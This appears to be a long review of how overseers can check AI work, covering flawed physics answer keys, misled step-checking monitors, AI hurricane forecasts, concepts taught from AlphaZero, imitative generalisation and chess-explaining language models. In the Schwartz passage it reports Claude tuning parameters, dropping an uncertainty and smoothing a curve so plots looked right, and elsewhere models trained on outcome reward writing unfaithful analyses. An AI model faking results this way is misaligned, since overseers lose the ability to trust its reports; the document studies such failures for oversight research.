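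Ansari and colleagues found faults in 86 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) judged the official answer wrong or unphysical for 16 of 99. The first count is higher partly because it includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, but even 16 of 99 is a high error rate for a training reward.

### What a wrong key teaches

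Suppose a trainer used the star question with its original key, −√2. If a dozen attempts all reached 2 − √2, they would all score zero, and a training algorithm that compares attempts would have no basis for favouring any of them. If one attempt made a mistake in the last line and wrote −√2, it would earn the only point, and training would make that mistake more likely. But few attempts would make exactly that mistake, so training with this key would mostly waste effort.

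A wrong answer key does more damage when a model can easily reach the wrong answer. Another benchmark includes a question on whether a mass on a spring can ever return to equilibrium sooner with less than "critical" damping. The key's answer is no. Critical damping is the fastest way to settle without overshooting, but with less damping the mass can arrive sooner and swing past. Training on this key would reward a model for repeating a textbook rule and penalise it for working out the motion. A third question is about an electron's time of flight, with three options but no distance or speed. GPT-5.6 Sol answered that the time couldn't be determined from the information given. The key's answer is 33 nanoseconds, so training on it would reward a random guess a third of the time but never reward the honest answer.

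The problem gets worse as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol got no credit on 98 of the Humanity's Last Exam physics questions, but it was wrong on only 8 of them. A trainer who selected the questions the model still got no credit on, hoping to teach it something new, would mostly get questions with bad answer keys.

Checking the reasoning as well as the answer doesn't necessarily help, because a wrong answer key can mislead the checker. Yeadon and colleagues gave language models step-by-step physics solutions and asked them to find the first error. In one experiment, they showed seven of these monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were correct. The monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. When sound solutions were paired with a false "correct" answer, flagging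 rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. If the key were wrong, a process reward from such a monitor would penalise good steps for leading to the right answer. Having the monitor judge the steps before it sees the key would avoid this, although most of the monitors were poor at finding errors without one.

When the answer key is right, a matching answer to problems like these is good evidence that the argument behind it is sound. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer depended on that step in only two. Ren and colleagues flagged a far larger share of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam as hacks. The studies counted different things, since a numerical search can be a hack in Ren's sense without containing a false statement. Yeadon and colleagues had also removed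 multiple-choice questions, which are easier to get right by luck.

### Longer research

A day's calculation can be checked against a single number, but a research project needs other checks. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, each from a project that had taken at least two weeks. The agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has to review the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. A program checks its numbers, and if any are wrong, the agent scores zero, however well written the paper is. To pass, the paper must also meet every criterion that the task's author considers essential, as judged by another AI agent.

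None of the 26 model configurations, which included GPT-6 Astra, passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). Physicists who examined the failures mostly blamed loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, not gaps in knowledge.

The tasks are harder than those in *TheoPhysEval*, but the standard depends more on human judgement. Authors write the criteria from what they learned doing the project, and some criteria require the agent to discover the key ideas. An agent that found a better route than the author's might fail those criteria. You et al. have a second physicist check trial runs for correct work that the grading rejects, which helps if that physicist can recognise the better route.

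*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes such a project from the overseer's side. In December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles from colliding electrons and positrons. He wanted to correct the theory's prediction at a point where the usual approximations break down. He chose a problem that an expert could solve without AI so that he could check every step.

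Within days Claude had written a 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations. Schwartz read it and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. For a later plot, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. The formula the whole paper relied on was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz didn't spot this right away and needed hours to confirm it. Claude then fixed it after one short instruction.

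The correct final plot looks much like the faked one. Schwartz could trust it because of standard cross-checks, such as whether the formula gives known results in simpler cases, but had to tell Claude which checks to run. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but in a few cases they all missed the same terms. Overseeing the project took 50–60 hours, while the work would have taken an estimated three to five months without AI. Newer models calculate much better than Opus 4.5, but a plot is still weak evidence when the model being judged produced both the theory and the comparison.

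### Scoring a hurricane forecast

A forecasting model can't affect the storm it predicts. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre at a given time. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, also splits the error into a part along the storm's path (too fast or too slow) and a part across it (too far left or right). If a forecast puts the centre 60 nautical miles behind its true position and 80 to the right, the track error is √(60² + 80²) = 100 nautical miles.

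Some storms are harder to predict than others, so forecasters also compare a forecast's error with that of a simple baseline, which uses the storm's recent motion and the typical behaviour of past storms. If the baseline misses by 400 miles and the forecast by 100, the forecast's error is 75% smaller. Analysts have to estimate the storm's true position from satellite images and other observations, but they can do this without understanding the forecast.

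Google DeepMind trained its WeatherNext Cyclones model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces an ensemble, a set of possible futures up to 15 days ahead. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the model's developers tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025. Its forecasts of track, strength and size were about as accurate as those that leading models make a day closer to the event.

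Meteorologists had thought that predicting a storm's strength required a detailed picture of its core, but the model does it well with coarse data, on a grid of 28 km squares. Nobody can fully explain how, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) leaves the question open.

### The model and the official forecast

The US National Hurricane Center worked with DeepMind's model during the 2025 hurricane season, according to Google DeepMind. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days, while its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate.

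The official forecasters could consult DeepMind's output, so these figures don't compare the model with people working without it. Copying its tracks would probably have lowered their average error, but they accept some extra error on purpose. A model's track can jump back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that stays steady unless there is a real change. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall, but its track jumped around. James Franklin, the former center official who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had converged on the final track sooner. Average track error doesn't measure steadiness, so a forecaster rewarded only for reducing that error would have no reason to keep the forecast steady.

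Forecasters can use a model without knowing its reasons by learning where it tends to go wrong. Meteorologists call model output "guidance" and allow for each model's known biases, as The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* explains. They also combine models. One aid at the center draws on the models that have performed best and corrects their biases as the season goes on. In 2026 it beat both DeepMind and the official forecast on storm strength. Averaging two forecasts cuts the typical error by about 29% if their errors are unrelated and typically the same size. The gain shrinks when models make the same mistakes, as Schwartz's three checkers sometimes did.

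A model can deserve trust on one quantity and not on another. The AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple climatological average. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* attributes this to a coarse grid and to training that produces a single forecast. If a storm is equally likely to have winds of 80 or 140 knots, a model that minimises its average squared error will predict 110, which is 30 knots off either way and too low in the more dangerous case.

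*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that learns a forecasting model's errors and adjusts for them. Claude Fable 5 designed and built it in a few hours, with a few prompts from one scientist. Local 10 reported that in tests on 2025 storms, it cut the error in forecast storm strength to about a third of what it had been. Nobody had to approve Claude's design step by step, because the scientists could compare the corrected forecasts with what the storms had done.

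### When a track record is enough

Hurricane forecasting suits this approach because the results arrive within days, forecasters make many predictions a season, and the model can't influence what it is judged on. Schwartz's project had none of these advantages. Formal proof can also keep the check independent of the model, but only for claims that people can state exactly.

There must also be enough forecasts to average out luck, and the sample-size calculation for Go applies here too. The number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts, because successive forecasts of one storm share much of their error, just as positions from one game of Go share a result. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind's model did best at up to three days ahead in its first real-time test, on Hurricane Erin, whereas evacuation planning depends most on forecasts three to five days ahead. Over many storms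 in 2026, the model did especially well at four and five days.

The main objection is that the most dangerous storms are rare, so a good record may consist mostly of easier ones. A model with a 5% chance of a disastrous miss on each storm would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 60 storms without one (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), and a model with a 1% chance of a miss would do so more than half the time. Forecasting has the advantage that no adversary is searching for the model's weaknesses, as the programs that beat KataGo did, but this also means a weakness can stay hidden until a storm happens to expose it.

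The evidence on extreme storms is encouraging but incomplete. In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica, which helped the center warn people early. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) compared several AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. A DeepMind model of the same type forecast location better, taking its stated uncertainty into account, for 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated. The paper concluded that AI models can capture physical relationships that hold well beyond typical weather, but it also found problems with forecasts of storm strength and with the spread of the ensembles.

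DeepMind has increased its ensembles from 50 members to 1,000, partly to catch rare events. A 50-member ensemble will miss an event with a 1% chance of happening about 60% of the time, while a 1,000-member ensemble will almost always include it. A larger ensemble helps only if the model gives the event roughly the right probability. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a newer DeepMind model, reports slightly more accurate forecasts of cyclone track and strength. It also reports that the model's ensembles are generally too narrow for strength and size, more so than its predecessor's. This may be because the larger model has fitted its cyclone data too closely. Drawing more samples from too narrow a range makes a forecast look more thorough, but it doesn't reduce the overconfidence.

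It is harder to test how well the models would work in changed conditions. These results cover storms from 2023 to 2026, so they are weak evidence about a much warmer climate. Physics-based models have an advantage there because the laws of motion and heat will still apply, although these models also rely on approximations tuned to past weather. Forecasters can run both kinds of model and investigate when they disagree, but they can't assume that the one they understand is safer. Gizmodo reported that the main US physics-based model kept predicting that Melissa would turn out to sea, which never happened, and that its five-day forecasts were off by more than 500 miles on average.

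## Chess grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

Hurricane forecasters can use DeepMind's model without understanding whatever it has learned about storms. In chess, researchers have tried to teach people what a program has learned. Such teaching might help an overseer understand a good reason that they could not follow at first.

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess entirely by self-play, without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues found that they could still read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. They then tried to teach some of these to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

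### Finding a concept nobody has named

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues searched two layers, one of which, layer 19, produces 16,384 activations. They treat a concept as a direction in the space of activations, given by a list of weights, v, with one weight per activation. Multiplying each activation in a list z by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present.

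Nobody could label examples of unknown concepts, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead. They compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had rated lower, on the assumption that some concept accounted for the difference. For each concept they solved the problem

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is those t moves into a rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant detail. In practice the inequality needs a minimum margin, because all-zero weights would otherwise satisfy it. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

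Suppose a layer had only three activations, and one step gave (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.3, 0.2, 0.7) in the rejected one. The vector v = (1, 0, 0), which uses only the first activation, would score the preferred line higher. But it would score that line lower at the next step if the activations there were (0.4, 0.6, 0.1) in the preferred line and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) in the rejected one. Using v = (1, 1, 0) instead would score the preferred line higher at both steps, with 1.1 against 0.5 at the first and 1.0 against 0.6 at the next.

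A direction found this way correlates with AlphaZero's preference but may not have caused it. The method also misses any concept that the network doesn't store as a single direction.

### Is it teachable, and is it new?

Most candidate concepts were useless. Some were familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to a weaker network. They collected positions in which the concept favoured AlphaZero's preferred line. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions, then tested it on the rest.

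As a control, the researchers trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less than when it studied a concept's positions, even when it was tested on random positions. The student therefore learned well from the concept positions, but part of what it learned seems to have been better chess in general.

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers chose positions where two strong versions disagreed about the best move. To check each concept against human play, they ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted a set of basic patterns from each group. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced the concept's vector more accurately than the human ones, however many patterns the researchers used. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the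 grandmasters' in 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the grandmasters' games lack. But grandmasters may know ideas that don't appear in the sampled games.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the comparison with human games removed 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both.

### The lessons

Each grandmaster studied a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase. They never named or described a concept, or told the players which puzzles belonged together. The three phases took two hours, one hour and two hours, according to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge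 Gap* (2023).

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. According to the preprint, the right move for the wrong reason counted as wrong, so the scores also depended on someone's judgement of the players' reasoning.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
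| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further forward, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king because the pawn has moved. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. That trade gives up nine points for six by the usual piece values, and it would lose the game if the pawn had not advanced.

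Another puzzle for the same concept involves preparing to sacrifice a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. Even so, the player who studied this concept solved two of the four new puzzles, after solving none of the first four.

### How much the scores show

All four players improved, but the evidence is weaker than the published statistics suggest. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would be eight or more rises about 5.5% of the time.

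Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error is too small for these counts. The net gain is 11 puzzles, from eight rises and two falls. Even the least spread-out way to get that total, with five gains of two, three gains of one and two losses of one, gives a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain might still pass a conventional significance test, but by a much smaller margin.

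The study had no human control group. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions might also have improved, just by learning to expect strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it because they already look for moves that aren't obvious. The worry is still worth taking seriously because the student network improved when trained on random positions. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and a larger one would need a control group to separate the effect of the concepts from that of learning to expect such moves. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to use the knowledge in superhuman game programs to teach people.

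### Learning as a test of reasons

The experiment still suggests a test for an overseer who can't tell whether a reason is good. The overseer can learn the reason before approving of it, then try new problems and see whether their results improve. A grandmaster who judged the bishop's detour by ordinary principles would probably have rated it poorly, but could still find that studying such moves helped.

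The study needed an independent measure of its results but didn't have one. It scored players on their agreement with AlphaZero, so any mistake AlphaZero makes consistently would count as something worth learning. A Go player graded on agreement with KataGo could have scored higher by copying its failure to recognize ring attacks. Counting wins would avoid this problem, but, as with Go programs, it could take thousands of games to detect a modest improvement.

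Teaching experts is also slow. Five hours of a champion's time covered three or four concepts, while a training run may need millions of judgements. Teaching a student network instead takes less human time, but an earlier version of AlphaZero may easily learn ideas that no person could.

A made-up rationale for AlphaZero's move might help players as much as the real one. That is fine if the aim is to make people better at chess, but an overseer who wants to know why the model acted needs the real rationale.

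### Imitative generalisation

Christiano's proposal, imitative generalisation, builds a similar test into training. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes explains it with an example in which people have to label photos of dogs by breed but don't know the breeds. They have a set of labelled photos, D, in which every husky is standing on snow. In the new photos they have to label, some huskies are on grass. A network trained on D might learn that a white lower half of the photo means "husky", and then fail on the new photos.

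Instead of training a network to label the photos directly, the method searches for instructions, z, that people could use to label them. It picks the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every photo x in D and its correct label y. P(z) is the human's prior, meaning how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts the instructions gives to the correct label. In practice, models would learn to predict both judgements, because people couldn't make them often enough. People would then use the winning z to label a sample of the new photos, and another model would learn to imitate them on the rest.

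Suppose D has 20 photos and there are two candidates for z. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. People give this a prior of 1 in 100, and using it they assign 90% to each correct label. The other says to look for white in the lower half of the picture. People give that a prior of 1 in a million, but it fits slightly better, at 95% per photo. With natural logarithms, the scores are

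fluffy dog: ln(0.01) + 20 × ln(0.90) ≈ −4.6 − 2.1 = −6.7

white background: ln(0.000001) + 20 × ln(0.95) ≈ −13.8 − 1.0 = −14.8.

The sensible description wins because its score is closer to zero. But each photo narrows the gap by about 0.054, so the snow rule would win once D had more than about 170 photos of the same kind. As in AlphaGo's search, human judgement counts for less as evidence builds up. A strange idea can therefore overcome people's doubts if the data keep favouring it, whether it is true or false. Labelled photos of huskies on grass would show which description is right, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has labels for the new situation.

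Rewarding a model for correct predictions and sensible-sounding explanations would be simpler, but it wouldn't tie the explanation to the reasoning behind the prediction. A model could identify huskies by the snow, write about their wolf-like coats, and collect both rewards. It would then mislabel huskies photographed on grass, even though its explanation was true. Imitative generalisation scores the explanation, z, only by how well people can predict with it. People using z, or a model imitating them, then produce the new labels, so those labels depend on the explanation.

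### Knowledge that may not fit in a lesson

Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Its biggest difficulty is the size of z. A few lines may be enough for huskies, but a large network may have learned more than anyone could read. Christiano suggested that z could be as large as a library, with AI assistants finding the relevant passages or debating what they imply. He later thought z might have to look much like the network's own weights for people using it to match the network's performance.

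One version of the proposal makes z a neural network with labels on its parts. A blind person could identify dogs from the outputs of parts labelled "pointed ears" or "fluffy coat", without working through the image pixel by pixel. But the labels could be false. A part that responds to snow could be labelled "husky" and still do just as well on the original photos. People are supposed to catch this when they judge how plausible z is, perhaps by noticing that the ears and tail have no effect on the "husky" part.

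Someone who can read only a little of z at a time may not be able to judge the whole. For example, these three statements about a roll of a four-sided die can't all be true: it shows 1 or 2, it shows 1 or 3, and it shows 2 or 3. But any two of them can be true together, so an overseer who compared them in pairs would find nothing wrong. Larger sets of statements can contain contradictions that people miss even when they check more than two at a time.

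Some skills may be impossible to put into words. Learning to recognise a breed is harder from a description than from photos, and someone who has just read a good guide may still do worse than someone with years of practice. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by showing moves, but they worked with some of the best players in the world and taught them only concepts that had already helped another network.

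Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Much of its skill may therefore be hard to teach, though the result doesn't rule out that people could learn new concepts from it, as the grandmasters were trying to do with AlphaZero.

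## Chess-playing language models: explanations checked by an engine, moves taught by a weaker model

AlphaZero taught the grandmasters with moves alone. A language model can also write reasons for its moves, which is more convenient for an overseer if the reasons are accurate and had some influence on the choice. Chess is a good setting for testing both conditions, because an engine such as Stockfish plays far better than any person and can check many claims about a position. Researchers have also used chess to study the opposite case, where a strong language model learns from a much weaker one.

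### Checking claims with an engine

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a method they call verifiable process supervision. They first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 synthetic reasoning traces with a fixed layout. Each trace covers three candidate moves. For each move, it includes whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, followed by a likely continuation, a score in pawns and a chance of winning. The trace ends with the chosen move, which is the candidate with the highest chance of winning. Each kind of claim appears in the same form in every trace, so a short program can extract it without interpreting the prose.

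Reinforcement learning came next. The reward for each attempt was

R = R_form + R_acc + λ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K).

R_form rewards the correct format, and R_acc is a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. Each r scores one kind of claim from 0 to 1, and λ, which Kim and colleagues set to 1, balances the scores for the claims against the score for the move. Stockfish had already analysed the training positions, so checking a claim required only a quick comparison. A stated chance of winning earned full credit if it was within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and nothing if it was more than 10 points off. Credit fell linearly in between, so a model that wrote 82% where Stockfish had 87% would earn 1 − (5 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1), or about 0.5.

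The weights w change during training to shift the reward toward the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong. The program keeps a running average μ of recent scores on each kind of claim and makes that kind's weight proportional to exp((1 − μ)/T), with a minimum so that no kind of claim drops out. Suppose a model's recent scores average 1.0 on spotting checks and 0.05 on predicting continuations. With T = 1, continuations get e^0.95 ≈ 2.6 times as much weight as checks.

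The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated chance of winning and Stockfish's estimate, so an error of 0.310 means an average gap of 31 percentage points. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest.

| Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
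|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic traces only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Then rewarded for the move | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Then rewarded for the move and checked claims | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled the model's accuracy but made its analysis worse. The analysis deteriorated more in a model based on Llama, whose consistency fell from 0.978 to 0.312. Adding the checked claims to the reward repaired the analysis without reducing accuracy. It didn't noticeably improve the choice of moves, so the benefit was a more informative trace.

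Some of the damage from rewarding only the move came from models omitting win rates rather than stating wrong ones. Kim and colleagues counted a missing win rate as an error of 100 percentage points, and noticed that models trained this way often left win rates out or gave nearly the same one for every move. The 4-billion-parameter model's average error reached the maximum of 100 points, which suggests that it had mostly stopped stating win rates. Missing win rates are bad for an overseer, but less misleading than confident wrong ones. Even with the checked claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's error averaged 22 points.

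Kim and colleagues also edited the traces to see whether the final move depended on them. When they changed which candidate move had the highest win rate, the model trained on checked claims changed its move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on moves alone. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to affect the answer in this way. But a model could settle on a move early, write a high win rate next to it, and still follow an edited number. The test therefore shows that the answer follows the trace, but not how the model arrived at the numbers.

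### What the engine cannot check

Stockfish can confirm that a move wins a pawn or that Black will probably win, but it can't check a sentence such as "this move looks slow, but it leaves White's king short of defenders". Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving such sentences out of their traces, which resemble Stockfish's output of a line of moves with an evaluation. For AlphaZero's bishop detour, such a trace would show the retreat and a good score, and the reader would have to work out the plan.

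A language model can judge strategic prose, but perhaps not well enough for its scores to be used in training. To compare this method with engine checking, Kim and colleagues trained a model using GPT-4o-mini to reward traces for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The trained model wrote in an informal, thinking-aloud style, and the researchers suspect the judge scored self-questioning as if it were care. Two other language models rated its traces at 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for the engine-checked traces.

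The method also needs an engine stronger than the model. Kim and colleagues estimated their model's rating at about 1,700, the level of a decent club player, so Stockfish was almost always right when the two disagreed. If a model found a better continuation than Stockfish's, the same reward would mark it as an error.

### Prose from a silent expert

Other researchers wanted explanations closer to a chess teacher's. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash puzzles with Stockfish's solutions and told it to write as if it were discovering each answer, without hinting that it had been given the solution. They trained a small model, C1, on about 40,000 of these texts and then rewarded it for correct moves. C1 solved 48.1% of test puzzles, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.8% without Stockfish's help.

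Each training text is, by design, a false account of how the move was found. C1 has to find its moves without seeing the answer, so its traces could be more genuine than the ones it learned from, but correct moves alone are not enough to show that they are.

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) started instead from Leela, a chess network that plays at a near-superhuman level without search but outputs only move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw or loss. They added new layers that give a small general-purpose language model access to Leela's internal activations. They trained these layers on questions that a program could grade, starting with where the pieces stand and working up to which pieces would attack a square several moves later.

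Bhaskar and colleagues then used examples from GPT-5.6 Sol to teach the model the format of an explanation, and improved the model over seven rounds. In each round, the model explained a position and named three promising moves, then explained the positions those moves led to. Another language model merged these into a new explanation of the original position. The researchers found the first move where the new explanation's predicted line differed from the old one's, and discarded the new explanation if Stockfish rated its move worse. They trained the model on the explanations they kept. This method resembles how AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search, but uses text instead of numbers.

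The finished system, QUEEN, reached an estimated rating of 2697, up from 1782 before the seven rounds. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201. The median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess has a blitz rating of 2730. Each model played only 32 games, and even if all 32 were evenly matched and decisive, the standard error would be about 60 points. QUEEN's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini is convincing, but the test is too imprecise to show whether QUEEN is above or below the median grandmaster.

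QUEEN's recommendations were better than the analysis supporting them. Bhaskar and colleagues defined a mistake as a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%. In 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's first move avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time, but its whole predicted line did so only 66.6% of the time. So in about 30% of positions, it recommended a sound move but supported it with a line that contained a later mistake. Gemini had the same problem, with 89.0% for first moves and 63.0% for whole lines.

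QUEEN's prose was weaker still. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave it 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, which included describing forks, pins and the purpose of each move correctly. Sol gave itself 3.61, which may be too high, but it also gave 2.94 to GPT-5.6 Luna, a much weaker player with an estimated rating of 1822. Every round of training used Stockfish to filter the moves but had no filter for the explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that a false statement about a tactic can survive the merging step and enter the next round.

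### Whether explanations match decisions

Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's preferred move and make up a justification for it. They tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal good moves, and it chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them. This is good evidence against simple copying, but QUEEN might still pick its own move first and justify it afterwards.

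*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) tests how much a model's explanation of a chess move reveals about the move. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed explicit mentions of the move from each explanation, then had language models guess the move from the board and the remaining text. GPT-4.1-mini guessed its own moves correctly 38–40% of the time, while two other models were right only 6–10% of the time.

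A control on 50 of the puzzles suggests that the explanations identified the chosen move mostly by naming it. Llama 3.3 70B guessed GPT-4.1-mini's move 4.7% of the time from the board alone, 7.3% with the move masked in the explanation, and 68% when the explanation still named the move. Explanations that mentioned a standard theme for the type of endgame were often easier to match to the chosen move, but those moves were not reliably better.

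Irrelevant explanations also lowered accuracy. Parfenova measured how highly another model, Qwen2.5-32B, ranked the correct move among all legal ones. Given only the board, it ranked the correct move in its top three in 42% of puzzles. Adding a short explanation from a different puzzle cut this to 26%. A language model acting as overseer may therefore judge a position less accurately with a plausible but irrelevant explanation than with none.

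Low recovery doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The guessing models were poor at chess, and Llama returned a readable move in fewer than half of the masked cases. Masking can also remove part of the real reason. Conversely, a justification made up after the move was chosen could identify it perfectly. Kim and colleagues' edits come closer to testing whether the text affected the decision. GPT-4.1-mini rarely found the correct move in these puzzles, so Parfenova's results may not apply to a player as strong as QUEEN.

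### Learning from a weaker teacher

Stockfish could correct all these models because it was stronger than they were. To study an overseer who is weaker than the model, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They called it weak-to-strong generalisation when the large model ended up better than its teacher.

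This can happen because the large model may already have the relevant knowledge from its earlier training. The labels then only need to show it what the task is. To measure success, Burns and colleagues also trained the large model on correct answers and calculated the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

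With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training target to give weight to the student's own predictions, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student leans towards "no", which rounds to a probability of 0 for "yes". With equal weights, the target for "yes" is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, so training favours the student's answer.

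Chess puzzles were a harder setting. The argument for weak-to-strong generalisation depends on the student already knowing the subject, but Tang and colleagues note that language models have seen little detailed chess reasoning in their training data. The teacher's labels are also worse, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, while Kim and colleagues' puzzle positions had 27 legal moves on average. Burns and colleagues got their best chess results from bootstrapping, in which the weak model teaches a slightly stronger one, which then teaches an even stronger one.

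### Choosing which labels to use

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tried to discard the teacher's mistakes before training the student. They trained a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer, the probability that the answer was right. They kept only the answers with the highest estimates as training labels.

The teacher in the chess experiment was a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters that solved 6.9% of puzzles. Each student trained on 50,000 puzzles. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles the students solved.

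| Labels used for training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's, chosen at random | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Teacher's, filtered by trust | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Correct solutions | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

About 95% of the filtered labels were correct, even though the teacher was usually wrong. If the teacher did about as well on the training puzzles as on the test, it would have had to attempt roughly 690,000 of them to produce that many correct answers.

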